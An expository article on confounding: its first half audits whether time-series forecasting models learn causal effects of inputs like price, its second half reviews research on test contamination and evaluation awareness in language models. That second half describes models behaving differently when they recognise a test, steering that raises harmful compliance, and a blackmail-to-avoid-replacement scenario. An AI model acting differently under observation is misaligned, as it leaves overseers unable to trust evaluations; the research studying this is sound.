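Accurate forecasting models can badly misjudge what happens when a user sets an input. For example, the sales that usually accompany a low price are different from the sales that cutting the price would cause. Some recent models accept planned values of an input along with past data. A shop can supply two years of weekly sales and prices, plus the prices it plans to charge over the next two months, and get a sales forecast. It can then lower the planned price from £10 to £9 and run the model again. If the forecast rises from 500 to 560 sales a week, the shop will naturally conclude that the discount would sell 60 more.

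That conclusion is right only if the model has learned the effect of the price. Suppose the shop tends to discount when demand is weak. Underlying demand is then a confounder. The shop's records pair low prices with slow weeks, and a model that has learned this association may predict too small a gain from the discount, or even a loss.

Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, simulated this problem for the online fashion retailer Zalando. The simulation covered about 4,500 products, and a pricing rule cut the price of any that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the season, so discounts were deepest when seasonal demand was low. They compared a standard neural forecaster with a causal model that has three parts. The first part forecasts demand without using the planned discount, the second predicts the discount the retailer would normally choose,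 and the third estimates how demand responds when the discount differs from that prediction.

| Model | Forecast error, usual pricing | Forecast error, other discounts | Error in the effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forecaster | 11.5 | 16.3 | 45.8 |
| Causal model | 10.0 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| Causal model without the discount predictor | 11.0 | 20.5 | 89.1 |

Removing the discount predictor barely changed the forecasts under usual pricing but more than tripled the error in the estimated effect of discounts. The reduced model forecast about as well as the standard model, but its error in that effect was almost twice as large. On Zalando's real data, the causal model was more accurate when the pricing policy changed and slightly less accurate when it stayed the same.

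### What sales records can check

Real sales data show how much a shop sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at a different price. On real data, *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) therefore checks only the direction of the response, by counting how often a model predicts lower sales after a 10% price rise. This test can detect a response in the wrong direction, but not one that is half the right size.

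Past price changes give a rough idea of how much price affects sales. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) examined 38 lasting price changes and found that sales moved against the price in 63% of them. The pooled slope was −0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to 0.01, so the data are consistent with either a clear effect or almost none. A temporary price cut can have an effect several times larger than a lasting one, so a model that predicts one correctly can still be wrong about the other.

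More records of the same kind don't solve the problem. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026) argues that a manufacturer with a single price history needs to change its prices at random. Researchers who cannot run such an experiment can use a simulated system, where they know the true effect because they built it in.

### A history with a common cause, and one without

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, audited four models that accept planned inputs: Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5. Bai preregistered the audit, which means fixing the rules for judging the models before running them. Each simulated system has an input X, an outcome Y and a third series Z:

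- Z now = 0.6 × previous Z + noise
- X now = 0.5 × previous X + α × previous Z + noise
- Y now = 0.5 × previous Y + β × current X + γ × previous Z + noise

In the main experiment β is 1, so raising X by one unit immediately raises Y by one unit. If α and γ are both above zero, Z influences both X and Y and is a confounder. That produces an observational history. Setting α to zero produces a randomised history, as if somebody had chosen X without regard to Z. The test then works as follows:

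1. Give the model 512 steps of observational history and a planned future for X, and record its forecast.
2. Raise the planned X, run the model again, and divide the change in the first forecast step by the change in X.
3. Do the same with randomised histories.
4. Subtract the average answer for the randomised histories from the average answer for the observational ones.

Bai calls the difference between the two results the confounding gap. A model that had learned the effect would give 1 both times, so its gap would be zero. A model that had learned the association would give about 1 after a randomised history and more than 1 after an observational one.

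A model that ignores X also has a gap of zero. TimesFM-2.5 ignores X when it runs without the add-on for planned inputs, so its response is 0 both times. The gap is therefore meaningful only alongside the response for randomised histories, which should be close to 1.

### How large the gap should be

For least-squares regression, a formula gives the size of the gap. Suppose the user supplies the past of Z but not its future. The regression then estimates the direct effect of X correctly, but it has to guess the future of Z, and it bases the guess on the planned X. Its gap is

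γ × covariance of previous Z and current X / variance of X

with both quantities taken from the observational system. When α and γ are 1, the covariance is 2.23 and the variance is 5.20, so the gap is 0.43 and the regression answers 1.43 instead of 1. It treats the user's decision to change X as evidence that Z has changed too. Language models made a similar mistake when they inferred a simulated man's fitness from the way his coach spoke.

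If Z is hidden altogether, the formula is longer but the gap is similar in size. If the user also supplies the future of Z, the regression can adjust for it and the gap is zero.

### What the four models answered

| Model | Gap, Z hidden | Gap, past and future of Z supplied | Answer for randomised histories, Z hidden | The same, Z supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
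| Chronos-2 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with its add-on | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

The last two models ran on fewer settings of α and γ, so their gaps aren't directly comparable with the others', but each model can be compared with least squares on the same settings. With Z hidden, TabPFN-TS had about the same gap as least squares, and the other three models had gaps 1.26 to 1.64 times as large as least squares did.

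Bai also set β to zero, so that X had no effect on Y. With observational histories, the forecasts of all four models still showed an effect, averaging 0.44 for TabPFN-TS, 0.47 for Chronos-2, 0.48 for TiRex-2 and 0.72 for TimesFM-2.5. With randomised histories, they correctly showed an effect of almost exactly zero, so confounding accounts for essentially all of the effect seen with observational histories. TabPFN-TS's error is the hardest to attribute to missing information, because it had received both the past and the future of Z. The other models had received only its past. When they also received its future, their figures fell to 0.16 for Chronos-2 and 0.31 for TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

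Part of the excess over least squares comes from timing. In this system, half of each outcome carries over to the next step, so a lasting change in X takes several steps to have its full effect. Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 gave roughly the long-run association at the first step. A simple regression that leaves out the previous outcome has the same error and predicted these three models' gaps well.

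The preregistration had no category for gaps more than 1.4 times those of least squares, so Bai follows its rules and reports those results as unclassified. Bai labels the stronger interpretation exploratory.

### Supplying the confounder

When the confounder is hidden, a wrong answer may be unavoidable. To show this, Bai built pairs of systems in which X and Y had the same variances and the same correlation, but the effect of X on Y was 1 in one system and 0.5, 0.25 or 0 in the other. No method could tell the two apart without the confounder, Z. When Z's past and future values were supplied, least squares recovered the whole difference between the two effects, while Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it and TiRex-2 recovered 34%, so these two models did not use all the useful information they were given.

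In the main experiment, supplying the future of Z closed about 40% of the gap for Chronos-2 and very little of it for TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5. It made TiRex-2 worse, lowering its response for randomised histories from 0.95 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when Z had its strongest influence on Y. TiRex-2 seems to have given weight to Z at the expense of the input that the user wanted to change.

A longer history helped only a little. When Chronos-2 received the past of Z, its gap on one set of systems was about 0.98 with 512 steps of history and 0.85 with 2,048.

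### Better forecasts, worse directions

The most accurate forecasting models can be worse than a simple regression at predicting even the direction of an effect. In *DoTime*, Thumm, Anthony and Chen (2026) generate small artificial systems and run each twice, once undisturbed and once with an input set to a chosen value. One of their test suites covers eight causal structures, including some with a visible confounder, some with a hidden one, and a control in which the input has no effect.

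Bai ran 12,150 cases from this suite. In the table below, forecast error is the squared error as a share of the outcome's variance. "Confounded cases" have a visible confounder that a method can adjust for.

| Method | Forecast error | Direction of effect correct, all cases | Direction correct, confounded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.44 | 68% | 68% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.49 | 67% | 67% |
| Regression without adjustment | 0.57 | 77% | 79% |
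| Regression with adjustment | 0.63 | 60% | 81% |
| Average of past outcomes | 0.68 | 53% | 50–53% |

Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 had the lowest forecast errors, apart from a reference that is given the true answers, but the plain regression got the direction of the response right about nine percentage points more often. Choosing a model by forecast error would therefore have led to the wrong choice for planning.

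Bai takes this as evidence that a model can forecast well and still fail to adjust. But the plain regression doesn't adjust for anything either, and adjustment improved it by only two points in the confounded cases, so most of the models' deficit must have another cause. The adjusting regression does poorly overall because Thumm and colleagues designed it to fall back on the average outcome wherever its method doesn't apply.

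Thumm and colleagues reported 62% for Chronos-2 on a subset of 480 cases. Predicting the average of past outcomes got the direction right 67% of the time in their results but 53% in Bai's, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

They also trained two copies of the same neural network, one on series in which somebody sets the input and one on purely observational series. On the eight structures, both had a forecast error of 0.67 on the paper's scale, but the first got the direction right 66% of the time and the second 57%. Random noise accounts for most of the squared error in these systems, so it can hide a difference in how well two models capture the input's effect. The first copy lost its advantage on two other suites whose dynamics were absent from the training data.

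### When accurate forecasts do go with correct responses

In other systems, models that forecast more accurately usually also predict the effect of an input more accurately. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, tested three of the same models on simulated machines, such as a weight on a spring, driven by a random force, which rules out confounding. Across combinations of model and machine, the rank correlation between forecast error and error in the predicted effect was 0.92.

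This is because the force causes most of the movement, so a model can't forecast the movement well without handling the force well. In a shop, by contrast, sales may depend mostly on the season, so a model can forecast them well even if it misjudges the effect of price.

The models still responded too weakly. Chronos-2's predicted effects were 33–80% of the true size. The table shows its error as a share of the true effect, so predicting no change would score 1.

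| Simulated machine | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 with noise added to the history | Chronos-2 after further training | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Weight on a spring | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Wiener–Hammerstein (saturating) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Spring with friction | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The classical methods are equations that engineers fit to the same history. On the weight and spring, one of them needed 256 measurements to reach an error of 0.02, while Chronos-2 still had an error of 0.57 after 8,192. Adding noise to the recorded outputs makes the classical methods less accurate, but it made Chronos-2 more accurate, for reasons Won did not establish.

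TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS had errors of about 1.00 on all these machines. With their default settings, they predict each moment using only the input's value at that moment, but a push on a spring moves the weight later. In Bai's systems the input acts at once, which explains why the same two models responded strongly there. When TimesFM-2.5 was also given the previous 32 values of the input, its response rose to 81–108% of the true size, but the timing was still poor.

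### Too strong and too weak

Chronos-2 can respond too weakly to an input and also include the confounder's effect in its response. On nine of Bai's settings with a true effect of 1, its average response was 0.75 after randomised histories and 1.72 after observational ones, so confounding added 0.97 to a response that was otherwise too weak.

Confounding can also make a response look weaker. When the true effect was −1 and Z pushed X and Y in the same direction, Chronos-2's response was −0.80 with randomised histories and −0.42 with observational ones. A shop's records may well have this kind of confounding, because high demand raises both prices and sales while a higher price lowers sales, so the two effects partly cancel. A tester who saw only the −0.42 would need the result from randomised histories to tell how much of the shortfall came from confounding and how much from a generally weak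 response.

Bai also tested the models on two physical rigs, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose settings a computer changes at random. The full record shows the true effect of each setting. In a short stretch of the record, however, two settings can change together by chance, which confounds their effects.

In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2 predicted 33–47% of the true effect of the air intake on pressure, and TiRex-2 predicted 18–22%. These predictions hardly changed with the amount of confounding in each stretch of data, so the over-response seen in simulation did not appear. Bai describes this as indifference to the input, since a model that had adjusted for the confounder would have predicted close to the full effect.

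A model that responds weakly to an input can still have a smaller error than least squares. When the models received only the confounder's past values, Chronos-2 had a typical error of 11.3, against a true effect of 16.4. Least squares had a typical error of 34.8, because chance correlations often distorted its estimates. When the models also received the confounder's future values, least squares had the smaller error, at 7.9 compared with 10.5 for Chronos-2.

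### Input values outside the history

A planner may also want to try a price that the shop has never charged. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 37,665 tasks based on simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The simulators supplied the ordinary course of each series, but they were unreliable under extreme settings, so the researchers used their own formulas to add the effect of each input.

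Each history contains events in which the inputs change for a while and then return to normal. The model must forecast one more event. In a "Replay" task, the inputs take the same values as in a past event. In a "Novel" task, they go beyond anything in the history. A model's skill is the percentage by which its error is lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

Every model did much worse on the Novel tasks. Skill ranged from 48% to 85% on Replay and from −7% to 50% on Novel. Claude Opus 4.8, a general language model that read the numbers as text, scored highest on both, at 84.8% and 50.3%. Among the specialised forecasters, TS-ICL scored higher than TimesFM-3 on Replay (about 80% against 75%) but lower on Novel (about 24% against 42%). A test that only repeated old input values would therefore have ranked TS-ICL above TimesFM-3, which is the wrong order for somebody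 planning something new.

Replay tasks are easier partly because a model can copy what happened the last time the inputs had those values. Skill on Replay tasks barely depended on how many inputs changed at once. On Novel tasks, Claude's skill fell from 75% when one input changed to 19% when five did. With five inputs changed, a small specialised model called t0-gamma had the highest skill, at 27%.

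The size of the drop depends on the baseline used to measure skill. When Ashok and colleagues used linear regression, which also does badly on Novel tasks, the difference between Replay and Novel mostly disappeared for the specialised forecasters but remained for the language models and TS-ICL. The order of the models on the full benchmark stayed the same.

The Novel tasks are also severe. In most of the simulators, past events multiply an input by up to eight, and for many inputs the new event's multiple is 5 to 12 higher than the largest so far. Some of the formulas are exponential, so a few earlier events may not be enough to infer what would happen at such values. A model that fails these tasks might still be adequate for a shop that wants to try a price 5% above its previous highest.

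### Retraining on randomised series

Bai checked whether Chronos-2 already had the information it needed. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity correctly distinguished randomised from observational histories 96% of the time. Another simple model used the same activity to predict the true effect, and explained 71% of the effect's variation across observational histories.

The 96% is good evidence that the model distinguishes the two kinds of history. The 71% is much weaker evidence that it represents the true effect, because the effects in this experiment varied far more than the confounding did. By the least-squares formula, the confounded association alone would explain about 94% of the variation in the true effect. The size of the confounding could not be read from Chronos-2's activity at all.

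Bai then trained Chronos-2 further on 3,000 simulated series with randomised inputs, which took a few minutes on a laptop. The confounding gap fell by 78% when the past of Z was supplied and by 82% when its future was supplied too. However, the model's average error on 200 ordinary hourly series rose by 47%. Won had the same problem after training Chronos-2 on simulated machines: forecasts got worse for 82% of ordinary hourly series.

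Much of the increase in average error came from forgetting. Mixing in artificial series like those in Chronos-2's original training cut the increase from 47% to 10%. Bai then also restricted training to a small set of added parameters. Over three runs, this version reduced the gap by 52% and 61% while raising average error by only 1.4%. That met the preregistered goal of at least a 50% reduction with at most a 5% increase in error. Bai tried many recipes on the same tests before finding one that passed, so the exact figures may be slightly too favorable, but similar recipes gave similar results.

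The version that met the goal still gave confounded estimates. When it was given the past of Z, its estimate after observational histories fell from 1.72 to 1.46, about the same as least squares. Where X had no effect, it still estimated an effect of 0.41, down from 0.47. The version that needs more compute lowered that estimate to 0.25. On DoTime, the version that met the goal got the direction right 71% of the time, still less often than the plain regression.

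Further training also did not correct the strength of the response on real equipment. The more resource-intensive version predicted 63–73% of the true effect in the wind tunnel but 164–209% in the light tunnel.

### What simulated systems leave unsettled

A simulation can show that a model fails to separate association from effect, but it can't show how much confounding a particular shop's records contain. It also gives the model the right confounder, which a real planner would have to identify, have a record of and predict. The results for TiRex-2 show that even then the model may respond worse.

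These tests leave out some common problems. DoTime has no confounder with a trend or seasonal cycle, although seasonal demand is an obvious confounder for prices. In WhatIf-Bench every input affects the outcome, so a model never has to ignore an irrelevant or misleading one. The tests also score forecasts or effects rather than the decisions that matter to a shop. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026) sets up a more direct measure in simulated shops, based on the revenue a retailer gives up by charging the price the model recommends.

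Bai tried the audit on a public record from an electricity transformer, where nobody had randomised the input. Least squares gave an effect of −0.25 and Chronos-2 gave +0.08. The record had almost no variation in confounding, so Bai couldn't use the audit to determine whether either answer was right. Bai advises treating the difference between two forecasts as an effect only when the history comes from an experiment. A shop could create such a history by changing some prices at random for a few months, then check the model's predictions against the sales that followed.

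## Can exposure to a test, or recognition of it, confound the score?

A model can score higher than its ability warrants because its training data contained the test questions, or because it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers have measured the effect of exposure directly by training models on some test items and withholding others. The effect of recognition is harder to isolate because anything that changes whether a model recognises a test tends to change other things too.

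### Planting the answers

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show how many points it added to the score. Questions that leaked may also be older, better known or easier than those that didn't, so comparing a model's scores on the two kinds is confounded. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided this by deciding which items each model saw:

1. Write 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task leaves one value open and offers four candidates. An invented register determines the correct one, and nothing in the task reveals it.
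2. Insert each candidate into the program and run it on hidden data. Keep only tasks where exactly one candidate always gives the correct output.
3. Divide the tasks into two balanced halves. Train one copy of a model on the register entries for the first half and another copy on those for the second, repeating each entry 32 times in each of two formats. Give both copies the same filler text.
4. Have both copies attempt every task 16 times. For each task, subtract the accuracy of the copy that never saw the entry from the accuracy of the copy that did.

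Each task serves as its own control, so task difficulty cancels out. Singh ran the experiment with two models, and exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and language. The last three columns give the gain in percentage points.

| Model and language | Accuracy, not exposed | Accuracy, exposed | Gain, original task | Gain, paraphrased | Gain, fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
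| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Without exposure, the models could only guess, and would score 25%. An exposed copy that recalled a share m of the entries and guessed the rest would gain 0.75m, so the gains correspond to recalling about 4% to 14% of the entries.

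These figures can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. On an ordinary test, exposure adds nothing on questions the model would have got right anyway, so the gain depends on how many questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Singh planted the entries in a short extra round of training, which may affect a model differently from a web page seen once among trillions of words. Singh also set the sampling temperature and the strength of the added training separately for each combination, so the differences between the four gains may partly reflect those settings. Singh trained each copy only once, so the confidence intervals, though all above zero, don't include variation between runs.

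### What a drop on rewritten questions can mean

Once a model is trained, a tester can't go back and withhold a question from its training data. Testers usually rewrite the question instead and see whether accuracy falls. A drop suggests memorisation only if the rewrite is no harder than the original.

In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and used templates to make 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They reported that scores dropped consistently across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

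Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the rewritten problems had larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To adjust for this, they scored each problem by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so a problem containing 5 and 12 scores 1.8 and one containing 50 and 120 scores 3.8. When they included this score in the regression, the difference between originals and rewrites was no longer significant for four of the eight.

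The other 12 models may still have lost some accuracy. With only 100 original problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of up to four points, so the test could miss a real drop of a few points. The clear drops seem to have different causes. The drop for phi-2 disappeared when it wrote code to do the arithmetic, which suggests that large numbers were the difficulty. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models were small and are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

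The scoring rule can also enlarge a drop in score. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turns competition problems into several versions with different numbers. One small model, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, scored 10.8% on the original 2024 AIME problems. On the multiple versions, it scored 7.9% with partial credit and 3.2% when it had to solve every version of a problem to get credit. The stricter rule therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 7.6 points lost. The other 2.9 points amount to less than one problem, since the AIME has 30 problems a year.

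Rewriting a test can also fail to reveal contamination. In Singh's experiment, nearly all of the gain from exposure remained on the paraphrased tasks. With Gemma on SQL, the exposed copy's accuracy was only about a third of a point lower on the paraphrases, so a tester comparing the two wordings would have missed an effect of more than ten points. The paraphrases kept the code that identified each register entry, which made recall easier than it might be elsewhere. Even so, the result weakens the usual interpretation of tests like the one in *MathConstruct* (2025), where models scored about the same on olympiad-style problems and on GPT-4o's rephrasings. The similar scores show that the models did not depend on the exact wording, but the models could still have learned the problems in training. Changing the numbers is a stricter check on memory because it changes the answer, but it may also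 change the difficulty.

One way to control for difficulty is to give the same rewrites to a model that never saw the originals. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (2024) did this with two versions of Llama 2, only one of which had trained on the test. The clean version's accuracy barely changed, so the rewrites were probably about as hard as the originals. If the clean version had fallen by 5 points and the contaminated one by 15, the estimated effect of exposure would have been 10 points, assuming that harder questions affect both versions equally. Most commercial models have no clean version to compare.

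Current work is more cautious about what a drop in accuracy means. *RePro* (2026) checks its rewritten mathematics problems with formal proofs, then examines whether drops correlate with changes in length, wording, numbers or the complexity of the solution. It interprets the drops as sensitivity to rewriting and does not claim to prove contamination, which would require comparing the problems with the training data. Some models did better on certain rewrites.

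*BenchChecker* (2026) removes suspect items instead of rewriting them. It flagged contaminated bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Without those bugs, the ten leading entries lost more than 20% of their score on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, but less than 10% on bugs that take under an hour. The paper concludes that models rely more on memory when bugs are hard. That may be true, but the comparison is observational, and the flagged bugs could have been easier than others in the same time band.

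### When a model mentions the test

Some models mention in their written reasoning that a request may be a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. The term also covers differences in a model's internal activity between tests and other requests, and does not imply that the model is conscious.

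If a model behaves better in the runs where it mentions a test, that is only a correlation across runs. A blatantly harmful request may lead the model both to suspect a test and to refuse. The harmfulness of the request is then a confounder, as the species was in the cow test.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, report both the correlation and an intervention for the same three models. They first compared written requests where the model's reasoning hinted at a test with those where it didn't. They then "steered" the models by changing some of their internal weights along a direction associated with reasoning about tests. Steering QwQ one way raised the share of responses that mentioned a test from 17.7% to 57.9%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 0.8%. The table shows how often the models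 carried out harmful tasks.

| Model | Reasoning hints at a test | No hint | Unsteered | Steered towards awareness | Steered away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 16.4% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 46.1% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.4% | 43.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Steering towards awareness made all three models carry out more harmful tasks, though only slightly more for Qwen3, whereas the correlation suggests that awareness makes them safer. The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable, because the last three columns come from a different set of tasks, in which the model had to use a tool to produce something like a forged transcript. On the written requests, steering had no significant effect on how often the models complied. Abdelnabi and Salem think the correlation arose because the requests that raised no suspicion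 were less harmful.

Steering Qwen3 in either direction also increased the number of harmful tasks it carried out. If the steering had changed only the model's awareness of being tested, the two directions should have had opposite effects, so it probably changed something else as well.

The kind of test a model mentions also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Counting both as "awareness" could therefore make the average effect of awareness positive, negative or zero, depending on how common each is.

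### Changing the scenario

A tester can also change the cues in the request. In Abdelnabi and Salem's forgery tasks, unsteered QwQ complied with 36.2% of requests that named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and 69.7% of those that named an invented one, such as "Test University". The figures were 20.1% and 37.5% for Qwen3, and 12.0% and 20.8% for Distill-Qwen.

The names do affect the output, but not necessarily because the model recognises a test. A forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist can do little harm, so a model could reasonably comply more often even if it treated the request as genuine. The edit therefore changes both the cue that the request is a test and the harm that complying could do. A fairer comparison would use two equally plausible universities and put the cue somewhere that doesn't affect the harm, such as the format of the message.

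A tester can tell a model whether it is being tested without changing the task, but the result depends on the wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a marker when it detects a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the marker to nearly zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model in deployment. A tester who had tried only the second statement would have underestimated how much the behaviour depended on recognition of the test.

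Removing a model's remarks about a test may not remove its recognition of the test either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied two models trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program uses) more often in tests. The researchers resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The gap in type hints between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in the other. The result shows that a model's silence about a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test, but not how often ordinary models behave this way, because both of these were trained to do so.

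### Changing the internal signal

Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card, the report published with the model, includes an experiment on the model's internal features. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic looked for features that had grown stronger during alignment training and suppressed some of them. When Anthropic suppressed one for "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests, more strongly than a correlation across runs would, that the model's good behaviour in tests depended partly on something like recognising them. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice a fraudulent request from a real user, so suppressing it could make the model behave worse than it does in ordinary use.

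Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested for this kind of side effect in QwQ-32B. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed their activity at the level typical of the other sentences. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused fewer harmful requests.

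A check of whether the missing remarks explained the fall in refusals used only questions where the model didn't mention a test either with or without the intervention. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed, as a baseline, lowered it only to 54.5%.

They then repeated the intervention but kept the part of the neurons' output that pointed along a known "refusal direction", an internal signal that makes the model refuse. This let them divide the fall in refusals into three parts:

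- 4–10% came from runs that would have mentioned a test. This is the most that the missing words could explain, and it was not clearly different from zero.
- 48–57% came from the neurons' direct effect on the refusal direction.
- 39–47% came from everything else, including any unspoken recognition.

About half the fall therefore came from disturbing refusal itself. A tester who attributed the whole fall to recognition would have overstated recognition's effect by a factor of about two or more. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues have results for this decomposition in only one model, and a single direction may not capture everything that influences refusal, so the share of side effects could be larger.

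Their result is also the opposite of Abdelnabi and Salem's for the same model, QwQ. Reducing its awareness of being tested made it refuse less often in one study and carry out fewer harmful tasks in the other. Differences in the tasks or the methods of intervention could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, neither result supports a general rule about which way recognition biases a safety score.

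Other experiments suggest that these internal signals are not specific to tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a model with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised its test awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test questions from real conversations better than chance, but on individual questions it barely correlated with whether the model mentioned a test (the correlation was below 0.19 in every model). Steering along this signal could still make the models they steered mention tests more often, but strong steering caused Qwen3-32B to return empty responses. A change in behaviour under strong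 steering may therefore just reflect damage to the model.

### From the test to ordinary use

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 60% when it doesn't, and that recognition causes the difference. If it recognises half the requests in a test, it will refuse 75% of them. If it takes only 5% of real requests for tests, its refusal rate in ordinary use will be

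0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 60% = 61.5%

If the model mistakes half of real requests for tests, the rate will again be 75% and the test score will be accurate. The UK AI Security Institute makes this point in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). When the task itself makes the model suspect a test, and users bring the same tasks, the model will be about as suspicious in ordinary use. Cues that exist only in the test, such as an implausible company name, do bias the score.

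The calculation requires an estimate of how often a model mistakes real requests for tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to get one that includes cases where the model doesn't say it suspects a test. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but one description of its internal activity read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

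The descriptions sometimes contain false details, and nobody can check directly what the model had recognised, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It flagged tests more often than real use, and making a scenario more realistic lowered the measure. It flagged two of 50 transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic, both of them conversations about designing tests. That suggests a low rate in ordinary coding, although with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be as high as about 14%. These checks support the measure, but they don't show how much recognition changed what the model did.

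The calculation also requires the refusal rate when the model doesn't recognise a test. If a model recognises every test, testers never observe that rate. This is the same lack of overlap that prevents adjustment when no camel stands on grass. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a formal version of this argument. If a model's behaviour depends on any signal that accompanies testing, its behaviour in tests can't identify its behaviour elsewhere. This holds whether the dependence is strategic or a fragile habit learned in training, since the two look the same during the test.

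Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.
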